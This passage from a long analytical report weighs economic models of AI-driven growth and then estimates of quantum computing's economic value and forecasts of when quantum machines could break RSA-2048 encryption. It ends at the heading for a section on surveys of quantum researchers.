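Jones and Tonetti also let AI automate both production and research, yet they find only a small effect on output for decades. In a January 2026 draft, output is 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They attribute this to "weak links". People, who improve slowly, still do some of the tasks, and those tasks limit how much the others can raise output.

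Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. This explains part of it, but the optimistic models have weak links too. GATE's elasticity is well below 1, and Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The more important difference is how fast each model assumes automation will proceed. Jones and Tonetti base their speed on the history of American industries, in which machines took over tasks slowly. The 4% figure will therefore not persuade anyone who expects AI to automate work much faster than earlier machines did, but without that expectation there is little reason to believe the six-year figure.

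### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. They even show that a textbook growth model can produce it with innocent-looking numbers. Their objection is that five assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
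3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

GATE's results make the assumption of fast automation slightly easier to meet, because automating 50 to 70% of tasks would be enough. But cognitive occupations employ only about 62% of American workers. Reaching the middle of GATE's range would mean automating practically everything that managers, lawyers, teachers and office staff do, and reaching the top would also require robots. Optimists can reply that AI may speed up its own adoption. AI Frontiers gives the examples of automating compliance work and streamlining regulatory approvals, which steam and electricity could not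 do. That would help with paperwork, but a hospital would still need evidence that an AI system was safe. Fast automation looks like the hardest of the five assumptions to satisfy by 2040.

The assumption about spending is the elasticity argument in everyday terms. If accounting becomes almost free, people will spend the savings on things AI cannot supply, such as a house in a good location or a nursery with human carers, rather than buy a hundred times as much accounting. Moll and Imas call services like the nursery "relational goods", meaning goods that people value partly because of who provides them. As spending moves towards things AI cannot supply, even very fast improvement in accounting adds little to GDP.

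Epoch AI and Davidson et al. both tested such bottlenecks and still found explosive growth, at least when automation was fast. The fourfold example partly supports their findings, since it allows nearly double-digit growth for 15 years even though half of the economy's work never improves. But it also requires half of all workers to change jobs, and automation cannot increase the supply of land near a city centre.

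Optimists argue that the extra output will find buyers because every dollar of output is somebody's income. Money that workers lose goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or invest it. Trammell and Korinek find that output could explode while labour's share of income collapsed, and that wages might rise or fall. But owners may not want to invest while their customers are losing their jobs. Korinek and colleagues leave this problem out of their model, in which unemployment cannot cause more unemployment by reducing demand. The optimistic models therefore mostly assume that buyers will appear. Governments could make this assumption more realistic by giving people some of the income from capital.

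Growth theorists have given the cyber assumption much less attention, and Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among their omissions. Occasional damage would not be enough to prevent fast growth. Even if attacks destroyed 5% of output every year, the economy would be 5% smaller but could grow just as quickly. To hold growth down, attacks would have to destroy a growing share of output each year or frighten firms into keeping AI away from their important systems. The second seems more likely, and it would also slow automation.

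Trammell and Korinek's review gives reason to doubt that the last assumption, explosive research, is necessary, since automating production could raise growth dramatically without it. Explosive research would make double-digit growth much easier, and might be necessary to reach it within 15 years, which leaves little time to build machines. But unlike having buyers, it is not a separate requirement.

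A list of assumptions that must all hold can make any outcome look improbable. If each of the five had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, all five would have a 17% chance of holding together. But they are not independent, because AI that could do the work of research scientists could also do much other work and might help to defend computer systems. If one assumption holds, others are therefore more likely to hold. Moll and Imas's case is strongest for the assumptions that more intelligence would do little to satisfy, especially those about people's spending choices and the supply of physical inputs.

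### Why one model finds so little effect from research

Korinek co-wrote both the simulation with a singularity and the Anthropic scenarios. In the Anthropic scenarios, AI's effect on research hardly matters by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by then than it would have been without AI.

The number is small because, in the research equation, AI increases research input only by making the economy larger. The economy spends a set share of GDP on research, about 3.5% in 2024. If AI raised GDP by 5%, research input would also rise by 5%, and TFP growth would go from 1% a year to at most 1.05%.

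In the extreme scenario, GDP and research input are about a third higher in 2030. Dividing by 2.86 to allow for ideas getting harder to find implies that the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10% larger, but this would take decades. Most of the extra research has barely begun to add to the stock of ideas by 2030, because GDP only rises far above its normal path in the last two or three years. Research also depends on physical tasks, which AI cannot do in the model.

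Korinek and colleagues consider the result a likely lower bound because they left out some of the feedback. In their model, a new idea makes workers more productive but never makes AI better or automates another task. The assumed saving on each task instead includes the gains from AI improving AI, and it rises much faster in the extreme scenario than in the others. Some of research's contribution is therefore already in the GDP figures, counted as savings on tasks. The 0.6% is a fair estimate of what a bigger research budget would achieve by 2030, but not of what a million AI scientists would achieve.

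### Whether AI is already speeding up research

In some fields, AI has changed what researchers can do. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts protein structures in hours, while determining them in a laboratory used to take months. AI's recent results in mathematics are even more striking, but a proof doesn't require a laboratory, patients or regulatory approval.

Medicine is closer to the other extreme. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. If AI cut the design time to nothing, the process would still take seven years, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Many more candidate drugs would not help unless hospitals could run more trials or the candidates failed less often.

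Broad statistics on research showed no acceleration when AI Frontiers reviewed them in May 2026. Patents per American researcher had not started to rise, drug approvals took as long as before, and the disruptiveness of scientific papers, a measure of how far they replace earlier work, was still falling. This is reasonable evidence that AI had not yet transformed research as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about 2026, because patents and citations take years to accumulate and the most striking mathematical results came after May.

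A software loop would probably show up first in AI research, as faster improvement in the models. That alone would not prove a loop was running, because models would also improve faster if companies gave their researchers far more chips, or if people there had a few very good ideas. In terms of Jones's equation, faster improvement shows that one kind of idea is growing more quickly, but not how much research input produced that growth.

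### Observations that would favour each side

The models differ mainly on the speed of automation and the strength of bottlenecks, so those are the things to watch. AI Frontiers suggests several of the measures in the table below. The rows on spending and on the cost of machine workers follow from the growth models.

| What to watch | Favours much faster growth | Favours modest growth |
|---|---|---|
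| Research output | It rises with spending on computing | It still depends on the number of scientists |
| Patents per dollar of research | They start to rise | They continue their long decline |
| Clinical trials | More drugs succeed, and sooner | Success rates and approval times barely move |
| AI in regulated fields such as health care | Use keeps spreading | Use levels off |
| Spending on automated services | People buy so much more that spending holds up | Spending shrinks as prices fall |
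| Cost of a machine worker, compared with its output | It keeps falling as firms build more | Shortages of energy, chips or land push it up |

A more exact test of the software loop would be to hold an AI company's staff and chips constant. If its software still improved faster each year, the loop would be sustaining itself. No company is likely to run that experiment, but outsiders could approximate it if a company published how much computing power its research used and how much its software improved.

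Wages are a limited guide to whether AI could speed up growth. AI Frontiers proposes that if copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remain well paid, Acemoglu is right that AI can do only easy tasks. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive workers earn less than they would have without AI and other workers earn more, while GDP growth reaches 15%. Lower pay for copywriters and higher pay for electricians would therefore fit either view. Telling the two apart would require data on total output, or a fall in electricians' wages once robots could do their work.

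## Estimating what quantum computers would be worth

*Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) concedes that none of the experiments in which quantum computers have beaten ordinary ones is relevant to a commercial problem. An estimate of their economic value therefore has to start from problems they might solve later. For each problem, the forecaster needs to know how much faster a quantum computer would be, whether it would still be faster than ordinary computers of the same price, and how much the answer would be worth. Many published estimates leave out at least one of these factors.

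### Types of speed-up

Each step on a quantum computer takes longer than a step on an ordinary one, and *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a workshop report, says this is unlikely to change. A quantum computer can therefore be faster only if it needs fewer steps.

An exponential speed-up saves an enormous number of steps. Suppose an ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size *n*, and a quantum computer needs *n*³. At *n* = 60, the ordinary computer needs about a billion billion steps and the quantum computer needs 216,000.

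A quadratic speed-up reduces the number of steps to roughly its square root. Grover's algorithm, the best-known example, can find one item among a million in about a thousand steps.

| Speed-up | Problems | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, or close to it | Factoring, simulating some molecules and materials | Building a large, reliable machine |
| Exponential on paper | Some large systems of equations | Loading the data can take longer than solving the problem |
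| Quadratic | Searching, much of optimisation, pricing financial products by random sampling | Each quantum step is slow |
| None or unproven | Most business computing, most machine learning | No known algorithm with a useful advantage |

The word "some" in the first row excludes a lot of chemistry. Chemists often want to know a molecule's ground state, its lowest-energy state. According to *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025), researchers believe finding ground states is hard even for quantum computers. But they can efficiently cool a simulated system to a local minimum, where no small change lowers the energy further. Ordinary computers can't do this in general unless a widely believed conjecture is wrong. Real materials also lose energy as they cool, so a local minimum may be good enough for many purposes.

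### The break-even point

In *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*, Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023) say a quantum computer has a "quantum economic advantage" when it solves a problem faster than an ordinary computer of the same cost. For that, it must be powerful enough to run the problem, and the problem must be big enough that taking fewer steps makes up for each step being slower.

How big it must be depends on *C*, the number of steps an ordinary computer can take while the quantum computer takes one. If a search takes *N* ordinary steps and the speed-up is quadratic, the two machines finish together when

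$$N = C\sqrt{N}, \quad\text{so}\quad N = C^2$$

Choi and colleagues put *C* at about a million because an ordinary computer's steps are roughly 10,000 times as fast as a quantum computer's, and error correction turns each quantum step into about 100. The quantum computer is then faster only for searches that would take an ordinary computer more than a trillion (10¹²) steps.

At the threshold of a trillion steps, the quantum computer only ties with an ordinary processor, which would take 200 seconds at 5 billion steps a second. To be ten times as fast, the quantum computer needs a search 100 times as long, which would take the ordinary processor about five and a half hours.

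The table shows the threshold for the optimistic, central and pessimistic values of *C* that Choi and colleagues use. The last column shows the result of the same reasoning for the exponential example above.

| *C* | Quadratic speed-up: ordinary steps needed | Exponential speed-up: problem size needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 28 |
| 10⁶ | 10¹² | 36 |
| 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 43 |

Making the quantum computer 10,000 times slower hardly changes how big a problem must be for it to beat a classical computer if the speed-up is exponential, but if the speed-up is quadratic, the problem must be 100 million times as big.

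Loading the data can also cancel the advantage. Choi and colleagues give the example of searching DNA for a particular sequence. Reading a trillion letters, more than 300 human genomes, into the quantum computer takes about a trillion steps, so the computer loses its advantage unless it can reuse the same data for many searches. Grover's algorithm is better suited to searching candidates that the computer can generate itself, such as the trillion or so possible combinations of forty yes-or-no decisions.

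Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator*, turned this framework into a web tool that lets users change the assumptions. The consultancy Accenture funded their lab and employs two of them. The paper's values for *C* are about 6,000 for IBM's machines, 126,000 for QuEra's and 300 million for IonQ's. They differ because the three companies build their qubits in different ways. Squaring these values gives thresholds from about 36 million steps to about 90,000 trillion.

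Even these thresholds are too low if many ordinary processors can share the work. With *P* processors, the threshold rises to (*CP*)². In a 2024 update by Bobier, Langione and colleagues, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) put the price of quantum computing at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour and of ordinary computing at $0.05, so one quantum computer costs as much as 20,000 to 100,000 ordinary ones. On QuEra's figures, a search would have to last between 17 hours and four days for the quantum computer to match that many ordinary ones. The calculator's example assumes 100 million processors, which would raise this to ten years.

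These times also assume that checking each candidate takes a single operation. Checking whether a delivery schedule works might take thousands. At 1,000 operations per check, 17 hours becomes about two years.

Mejia and colleagues find that their results for factoring are much less sensitive to such assumptions. By the time a quantum computer has enough qubits to factor a large number, it is already far faster than the alternatives, so the number of qubits matters most. The machine's speed matters more for searching.

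### Why quadratic speed-ups rarely pay

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached a harsher conclusion. They compared a single ordinary chip, similar to one Nvidia already sold, to a hypothetical quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits that takes 10 microseconds per logical operation. They deliberately ignored several of the quantum computer's overheads.

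Even so, a special-purpose version of the ordinary chip could do about 52 billion times as many simple multiplications per second. With a quadratic speed-up, the quantum computer would have to evaluate the function it was searching 52 billion times to catch up with the chip. If the function contained just one multiplication, those evaluations would take 58 days.

Hoefler and colleagues then asked how complicated the function could be if the quantum computer had to break even within about two weeks. With a quadratic speed-up, the function could include only a fifth of one multiplication, or 68 of the simplest logical operations, which is too little for any useful problem. A cubic speed-up would allow 45,800 multiplications and a quartic one 2.8 million, so they recommend that researchers look for algorithms with at least a cubic or quartic speed-up.

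They regard chemistry, materials science and code-breaking as the most promising uses. They think other uses, such as weather forecasting, turbulent fluids, database searches and many machine learning methods, are unlikely to benefit, at least with current algorithms. They also expect quantum computers to suit problems with small amounts of data, because even the quantum computer they optimistically assume reads data 10,000 times more slowly than the ordinary chip.

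All three did this work at Microsoft, which sells access to quantum computers, so ruling out most of the proposed uses did not obviously help their employer. Their comparison is fair for searches that can be split among many processors, but it underrates quantum computers on problems that ordinary computers must solve one step at a time. They calculate that even if nothing can run in parallel, a quadratic speed-up would allow only several thousand multiplications.

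Later research on financial derivatives gives the optimists some support. In 2021 a team from Goldman Sachs and IBM estimated that useful pricing would require about 8,000 logical qubits. By 2024 two researchers, Stamatopoulos and Zeng, had used better algorithms to reduce this to about 4,700, according to PostQuantum's *McKinsey’s $600 Billion Quantum Finance Number Doesn’t Add Up. Literally*. But their machine would have to perform 45 million logical operations a second, 450 times the speed that Hoefler and colleagues assumed.

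### BCG's $850 billion

Bobier, Langione and colleagues (2021), in *What Happens When ‘If’ Turns to ‘When’ in Quantum Computing?*, estimated that quantum computing could create $450 billion to $850 billion of value "in the next 15 to 30 years". BCG's press release, *Quantum Computing Set To Transform Multiple Industries* (2021), describes this as annual value by 2040, though the paper's wording could easily be read as a cumulative total. The annual reading fits their method better, since their examples use yearly budgets. The 2040 date is optimistic, because it falls early in the paper's range, which runs from 2036 to 2051.

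BCG assumes that quantum computing would make a drug company's research up to 30% more efficient and that the company would keep 80% of the gain. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research would therefore save up to $2.4 billion a year. The 30% is the most important assumption, and it is harder to check than the arithmetic. BCG lists academic research, interviews and its own analysis as the sources for its valuations. A quantum computer could help chemists choose better molecules, but the company would still have to test them on patients.

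BCG also divided its estimate by type of problem:

| Type of problem | BCG's value, $ billion a year | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 175 to 330 | Strong for some molecules and materials, weak for fluid dynamics |
| Optimisation | 110 to 210 | Mostly quadratic |
| Machine learning | 95 to 250 | Mostly quadratic or unproven |
| Cryptography | 40 to 80 | Strong for code-breaking |

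Optimisation and machine learning make up about half of the total, although the evidence for a useful speed-up is weakest in these areas. BCG even values improving internet searches and advertisements ($50 billion to $100 billion) more highly than discovering drugs ($40 billion to $80 billion).

BCG has kept its long-term estimate the same since 2021 but has cut its short-term one. In 2021 it thought $5 billion to $10 billion of value could start to arrive within three to five years. In its 2024 update, it cut the figure for the years before error correction to between $100 million and $500 million a year, because errors had been hard to reduce and AI had done better than expected. BCG also says that 20% to 30% of the long-term value will come from uses nobody has thought of yet, a share based on earlier technologies.

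In 2026, BCG repeated the $450 billion to $850 billion estimate but wrote that mature quantum computing could create up to $3.5 trillion of "economic uplift". It did not explain how the two figures relate. In the same article, BCG warned that the early 2030s could bring extremely powerful quantum computers "with few practical uses", because researchers have not found enough algorithms for real business problems. This warning is hard to reconcile with BCG's confidence in the long-term figure.

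### McKinsey's $2.7 trillion

McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026) puts the "value at stake" from quantum computing at $1.3 trillion to $2.7 trillion by 2035. McKinsey asked experts by what percentage quantum computing might raise an industry's revenue or cut its costs, then multiplied these percentages by its forecasts of revenue and costs in 2035. Since those are yearly amounts, the total must be yearly too, although McKinsey doesn't say so in the headline.

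| Industry | Value in 2035, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chemicals, energy and materials | 450 to 800 |
| Finance | 400 to 600 |
| Travel, transport and logistics | 200 to 500 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medical products | 80 to 400 |
| Insurance, telecoms, electronics, cars and others | 150 to 400 |

More than half of the chemicals figure comes from new and improved products. McKinsey assumes three separate increases in sales of 1% to 1.5% each. Each would add $90 billion to $135 billion to forecast sales of $9 trillion. But the gain to the economy would be smaller than the extra sales, because a new pesticide costs money to make and some of its buyers would otherwise have bought an old one.

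The footnotes weaken the headline estimate further. McKinsey measures savings against today's technology, rather than what companies would otherwise use in 2035. Its descriptions of how industries would benefit combine the effects of quantum computing and AI. It also warns that the total overlaps with its estimates for generative AI, so adding the two would count some of the value twice.

In PostQuantum, Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum consultancy, examined McKinsey's finance estimate. He reproduced the total by multiplying McKinsey's revenue and cost forecasts by its percentages. But McKinsey also lists what share of each business quantum computing would affect, such as 50% of corporate banking, and the calculation doesn't use these shares. Including them reduces the total from $400–600 billion to about $175–270 billion. The percentages may already account for them, but McKinsey doesn't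 say. Ivezic thinks the case for quantum computing is much stronger in chemistry and drugs, but that the dollar figures there are just as poorly supported.

McKinsey's estimates have grown quickly. Its earlier article *Quantum computing use cases are getting real* gave a deliberately conservative estimate of $300 billion to $700 billion for pharmaceuticals, chemicals, cars and finance combined. The 2026 report gives $930 billion to $1.8 trillion for the same industries excluding cars. Some of the increase may come from broader definitions or larger sales forecasts, but it doesn't reflect any demonstration of a commercially useful quantum computer.

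Both consultancies have a commercial interest in these numbers. McKinsey tells companies that they "can no longer afford to wait and see", and it found in its own survey that companies spend their quantum budgets mainly on consulting and developing uses for the technology. Ivezic also has an interest, since he advises companies on quantum threats and recommends that banks spend on new encryption first.

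### Value to users and revenue for sellers

The quantum computing industry's revenue is tiny compared with these estimates. The *2026 Market Forecast* from QED-C, an industry consortium, puts the market at $1.4 billion in 2025 and forecasts growth of about 30% a year, taking it past $3 billion by 2028. If that growth continued, revenue would reach about $19 billion in 2035. McKinsey's upper estimate of value in that year is 140 times as large.

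Customers can gain far more than they pay, so these figures don't contradict each other. A company might pay $1 million for computing time and discover a catalyst that saves it $50 million. The ratio of sellers' revenue to the total value created is still a useful check. BCG expects sellers to earn $90 billion to $170 billion a year by 2040, or about a fifth of the value they create. McKinsey expects a market of $43 billion to $71 billion in 2035, or about 3% of its value estimate. That share seems low for companies selling a scarce machine that their customers can't easily replace.

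Analysts disagree even about the current size of the quantum computing market. BCG puts the 2025 market at $550 million. McKinsey estimates that quantum computing companies had revenue of $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion, but puts the market at about $15 billion. A forecast of market growth therefore can't be interpreted without its definition of the market.

Current revenue is also a poor measure of how useful the machines are. In 2024 BCG estimated that public orders supported more than half of the market. By 2025 companies had overtaken governments and universities as customers, but many were paying for trials. QED-C reports that 54% of the companies it surveyed see some chance of a "quantum winter" by 2031, meaning a lasting fall of more than 25% in research investment.

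### The cost of replacing encryption

A quantum computer that can break RSA would force governments and companies to replace much of their encryption. They have to start before such a machine exists, because a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them later. The work protects what people already have but doesn't make them richer, though spending on it may count towards GDP.

BCG's total includes $40 billion to $80 billion a year for encryption and decryption, half of it for companies. Suppose the companies' half is really what they would have to spend on protection. Leaving it out would lower the total by $20 billion to $40 billion a year, and subtracting it as a cost would lower the total by twice as much. But replacing encryption is largely a one-off job, so it would be wrong to subtract the full cost every year.

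McKinsey's finance chapter has a similar problem. It lists new encryption among the business opportunities in risk and cybersecurity, which it values at $95 billion to $155 billion. The chart attributes that value to detecting fraud and replacing older risk models. Ivezic points out that ordinary machine learning already detects fraud, and that security spending is revenue only for the firms that sell the protection.

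### Competition from AI and better classical methods

A quantum computer is worth only the improvement it offers over the best alternative. In BCG's example, a drug company saves $2.4 billion a year because quantum computing makes its research 30% more efficient. If AI alone could provide 20 percentage points of that improvement, quantum computing would add only 10, and the saving from it would fall to $800 million a year. McKinsey's comparison with today's technology leaves out this effect.

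Quantum computers already face competition from AI and from better algorithms on ordinary computers. AlphaFold predicts protein structures without a quantum computer, and BCG acknowledges in its 2024 update that AI has made progress on problems that seemed intractable in 2021. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* describes a quantum simulation of a magnetic material that beat brute-force calculation. Other researchers then reproduced the results on ordinary computers by using more of the problem's structure. QED-C finds that the industry has become less enthusiastic about quantum machine learning, while chemistry and materials make up nearly half of the near-term uses that companies name.

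Defenders of quantum computing reply that AI learns from examples and becomes less reliable on cases unlike them. BCG estimates that there are around 10⁵⁰ possible large molecules, so no set of examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A quantum computer could calculate a molecule's behaviour from the laws of physics, without data on similar molecules.

Physicists also argue more generally that an AI system running on ordinary chips is an ordinary algorithm, with the same limits as any other. If the conjecture behind the cooling result is correct, no AI on such chips can efficiently solve every problem of that kind.

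The argument is sound, but it concerns the hardest cases. A battery company needs good predictions only for the few hundred materials it might make, and approximate answers may be enough to decide which to test. Quantum computers are therefore likely to be most valuable for materials whose electrons interact strongly, where approximations can fail and reliable examples for training AI are scarce. Even there, AI might reduce sales of quantum computers if a small number of quantum calculations could provide enough examples to train a model to predict the rest.

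These adjustments suggest a much smaller estimate. Keeping only BCG's figure for simulation leaves $175 billion to $330 billion a year. If AI and better classical methods could provide half of that benefit, about $90 billion to $165 billion would remain, or roughly 0.1% of current world output. The one-half share is a guess, and BCG's original figures are not much better supported. The estimate also assumes a mature technology. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that broad practical uses will require between a billion and a trillion quantum operations, far more than any existing machine can perform.

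The true value could be higher if quantum computers led to an important new product, such as a much better battery, or if someone found a stronger algorithm for optimisation. McKinsey says it left such "black swan" breakthroughs out of its industry estimates. AI could help produce them, since Anthropic's Claude has already found new quantum attacks on encryption. A new quantum algorithm for scheduling aircraft or designing catalysts would add to the problems worth solving on a quantum computer, unless AI found a better method for ordinary computers first.

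## Forecasting when quantum computers will be powerful enough to matter

Most estimates of what quantum computers would be worth assume a mature machine, so a forecaster has to judge when one will exist. Many published forecasts estimate when a quantum computer will be able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number, often with a 24-hour limit. This milestone would be easy to check, and it is a rough guide to economic usefulness because breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations and broad practical uses probably need a billion or more.

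No existing quantum computer is close to being powerful enough to matter. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, puts the best hardware of June 2026 at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about 100 logical ones. Forecasters estimate when a powerful enough machine will arrive by extending past trends, calculating how large the machine must be, reading company roadmaps or asking experts. Some of their forecasts were for dates that have now passed.

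### Extending past trends

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, collected 52 reports of quantum computers from 2003 to 2020. For superconducting machines, the kind that Google and IBM build, they fitted one exponential trend to the record number of qubits and another to the record low error rate. They then combined the two trends into a measure called the generalized logical qubit:

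$$N_L = N_P\left[4\,\frac{\log(\sqrt{10}\,p/p_L)}{\log(p_{\text{th}}/p)}+1\right]^{-2}$$

Here $N_P$ is the number of physical qubits, $p$ is the error rate of a two-qubit operation, and $p_{\text{th}}$ is the error-correction threshold, about 1%. The target error rate for a logical qubit, $p_L$, is one in a billion billion. The square of the bracket is the number of physical qubits that one logical qubit needs. When $p$ is 0.1%, the bracket is 63, so a logical qubit needs 3,969 physical ones.

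A score of 1 represents a proof of concept of fault-tolerant computing, which stays reliable despite errors, and a score of 4,100 represents the ability to break RSA-2048. Sevilla and Riedel gave superconducting machines less than a 5% chance of scoring 1 before 2026, with a median date of 2030, and less than a 5% chance of scoring 4,100 before 2039, with a median date of 2050.

Google's Willow chip is a good test of the 2026 forecast. It has 105 qubits, and if its two-qubit error rate is 0.3%, the score is

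$$N_L = 105 \div \left[4\times\frac{15.98}{0.523}+1\right]^{2} \approx \frac{105}{15{,}200} \approx 0.007$$

Even an error rate of 0.1% would raise this only to 0.03, so by their own measure Sevilla and Riedel were right.

Yet Willow did show error correction working. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chip's best logical qubit survived more than twice as long as its best physical qubit. Many physicists would call that a proof of concept. Willow's score is so low because the formula requires an almost perfect logical qubit. A 105-qubit chip could score 1 only if its operations failed about once in ten million times.

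So the numerical forecast came true, but the phrase "proof-of-concept" probably led some readers to expect less progress than Google made. In the forecasters' defence, they fixed the number in advance, and Willow only stored a logical qubit and didn't compute with it.

The method had other weaknesses. A typical run used only 11 record qubit counts and six record error rates. The method also left out trapped ions, the technology behind Quantinuum's recent error-correction results. When Sevilla and Riedel tested the model by withholding data from recent years, nine of the ten results fell within its 90% ranges, which is encouraging, though several of those ranges were very wide.

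They expected the model to be too optimistic, mainly because error rates might stop falling exponentially. But the model also assumed that the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 would stay the same, and that number has fallen dramatically.

### Calculating how large the machine must be

A resource estimate is a calculation of how many qubits and how much time an algorithm would need on a hypothetical machine. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut the estimate to under one million with the same hardware assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates fewer than 100,000, but for a machine that would be harder to build.

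| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time to break RSA-2048 | Connections between qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Nearest neighbours only |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Nearest neighbours only |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | Many, some of them long-range |
| Pinnacle, 2026 | 139,000 | A week | Many, some of them long-range |
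| Pinnacle, 2026 | 400,000 | A day | Many, some of them long-range |

All five rows assume that 0.1% of operations fail.

Much of Gidney's saving comes from a 2024 method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher. Earlier versions of Shor's algorithm stored enormous intermediate numbers, while the newer method stores only their remainders after division by small primes. To multiply 8 by 9, for example, a computer could use the primes 3, 5 and 7. The remainders of 8 are 2, 3 and 1, and those of 9 are 0, 4 and 2. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 0, 2 and 2. The only number below 105 with those remainders is 72.

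The quantum computer can process one prime at a time and reuse the same qubits for the next. It also needs to compute only the leading digits of the result, because an approximate answer still reveals the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm relies on.

At first, this approach used about a sixth as many logical qubits as the 2019 method but raised the number of Toffoli gates from 3 billion to 2 trillion, too large an increase to be worthwhile. Gidney reduced the gate count more than a hundredfold. He also packed idle logical qubits more tightly and used a more compact way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume.

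The requirement fell from 20 million qubits to one million in six years, halving about every 1.4 years. The largest machines grew from 72 qubits in 2018 to about 1,200 in 2026, doubling roughly every two years. Better algorithms therefore narrowed the gap more than bigger machines did.

One reason is that a few researchers can improve an algorithm without building anything, and the improvement applies to every future machine. A larger chip, by contrast, needs new wiring, cooling and control equipment that must all work together. Software savings also multiply. If one idea halves the number of logical qubits and another halves the number of physical qubits in each, the total falls by three-quarters.

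Sevilla and Riedel's RSA forecast is out of date because the requirement has fallen. At an error rate of 0.1%, their score of 4,100 corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits, which was a reasonable estimate in 2020. Gidney's machine would score about 250. If scores rise exponentially between Sevilla and Riedel's two milestones, the median date for reaching the required score moves from 2050 to about 2043, and the date by which there is a 5% chance of reaching it moves from 2039 to about 2035. These figures are rough, but 2039 is no longer defensible as the earliest plausible date for breaking RSA-2048.

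The lowest estimates need more caution. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by Google researchers and others, points out that Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others, some far away on the chip. A standard design needs only four connections per qubit, all to neighbours. Engineers have not yet demonstrated even seven connections per qubit with the required long-range links in superconducting machines. Pinnacle's codes also have not been simulated extensively and lack a fast decoder, the program on an ordinary computer that works out which errors have occurred. A larger machine with simple connections might therefore be easier to build than a smaller one with complicated ones.

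Atoms are easier to connect because lasers can move them, but they are slow. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), new codes might bring the total below 100,000 qubits, but decoding them currently takes 30 to 100 milliseconds. The paper recommends a machine with several hundred thousand qubits as a better balance between size and speed. Trapped ions are also slow. With Pinnacle's design and typical ion speeds, a million qubits would take almost three months, and finishing in a week would require 12 million.

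A quantum computer's speed also affects whether a forecast counts as correct. Pinnacle's 100,000-qubit machine would take a month to break RSA-2048, so it would fail the usual test of breaking it within 24 hours. But a spy agency might be willing to wait a month for an important secret.

Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic, may be at risk before RSA because it uses shorter keys. The Google paper estimates that fewer than half a million qubits with simple connections could break the 256-bit version. A forecast about RSA-2048 could therefore be a few years too late for someone who relies on elliptic curves.

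### Company roadmaps

IBM has a good record of delivering the number of qubits it promised. In 2020 it announced chips of 127 qubits for 2021, 433 for 2022 and 1,121 for 2023, and it presented each one on schedule. But the largest chip did not become its best computer, because IBM turned to smaller chips with fewer errors. Its machine in the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues has 156 qubits, so qubit count alone would wrongly suggest that IBM had gone backwards.

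Other companies have been less punctual. Google hoped to beat ordinary computers at some task by the end of 2017 and announced in 2019 that it had done so. The hardware company Rigetti promised a 128-qubit machine for 2019, according to *Staying Ahead of the Race*, an article from the US defence research centre CSIAC. At the end of 2024, Rigetti's main machine had 84 qubits.

The online calculator by Mejia and colleagues turns roadmaps into dates for breaking RSA-2048:

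| Company | Type of qubit | Date implied by its roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra | Neutral atoms | 2028 |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | 2033 |
| IBM | Superconducting circuits | 2034 |

To get these dates, Mejia and colleagues extrapolate each company's planned qubit numbers exponentially and divide them by the ratio of physical to logical qubits. They start from ratios of 264 for IBM, 100 for QuEra and 32 for IonQ, and assume that all three fall by 23% a year. They base the 23% on IBM's plans to cut its ratio from about 400 in 2023 to 50 in 2033, but that is a fall of about 19% a year.

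The starting ratios also look generous. Quantinuum's best logical qubit used 73 physical qubits and still failed far too often for a calculation with billions of operations. Mejia and colleagues themselves regard the roadmaps as too optimistic, especially QuEra's. For its date to be right, the company would have to progress within about two years from a laboratory-scale machine to one that can break the world's encryption.

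A company that is already building a chip usually knows roughly when it will be ready, but a ten-year plan depends on components that nobody has made yet. A company raising money also has a strong incentive to make that plan ambitious. The roadmap dates are therefore more useful as the earliest plausible dates than as best guesses.

### Surveys of quantum researchers

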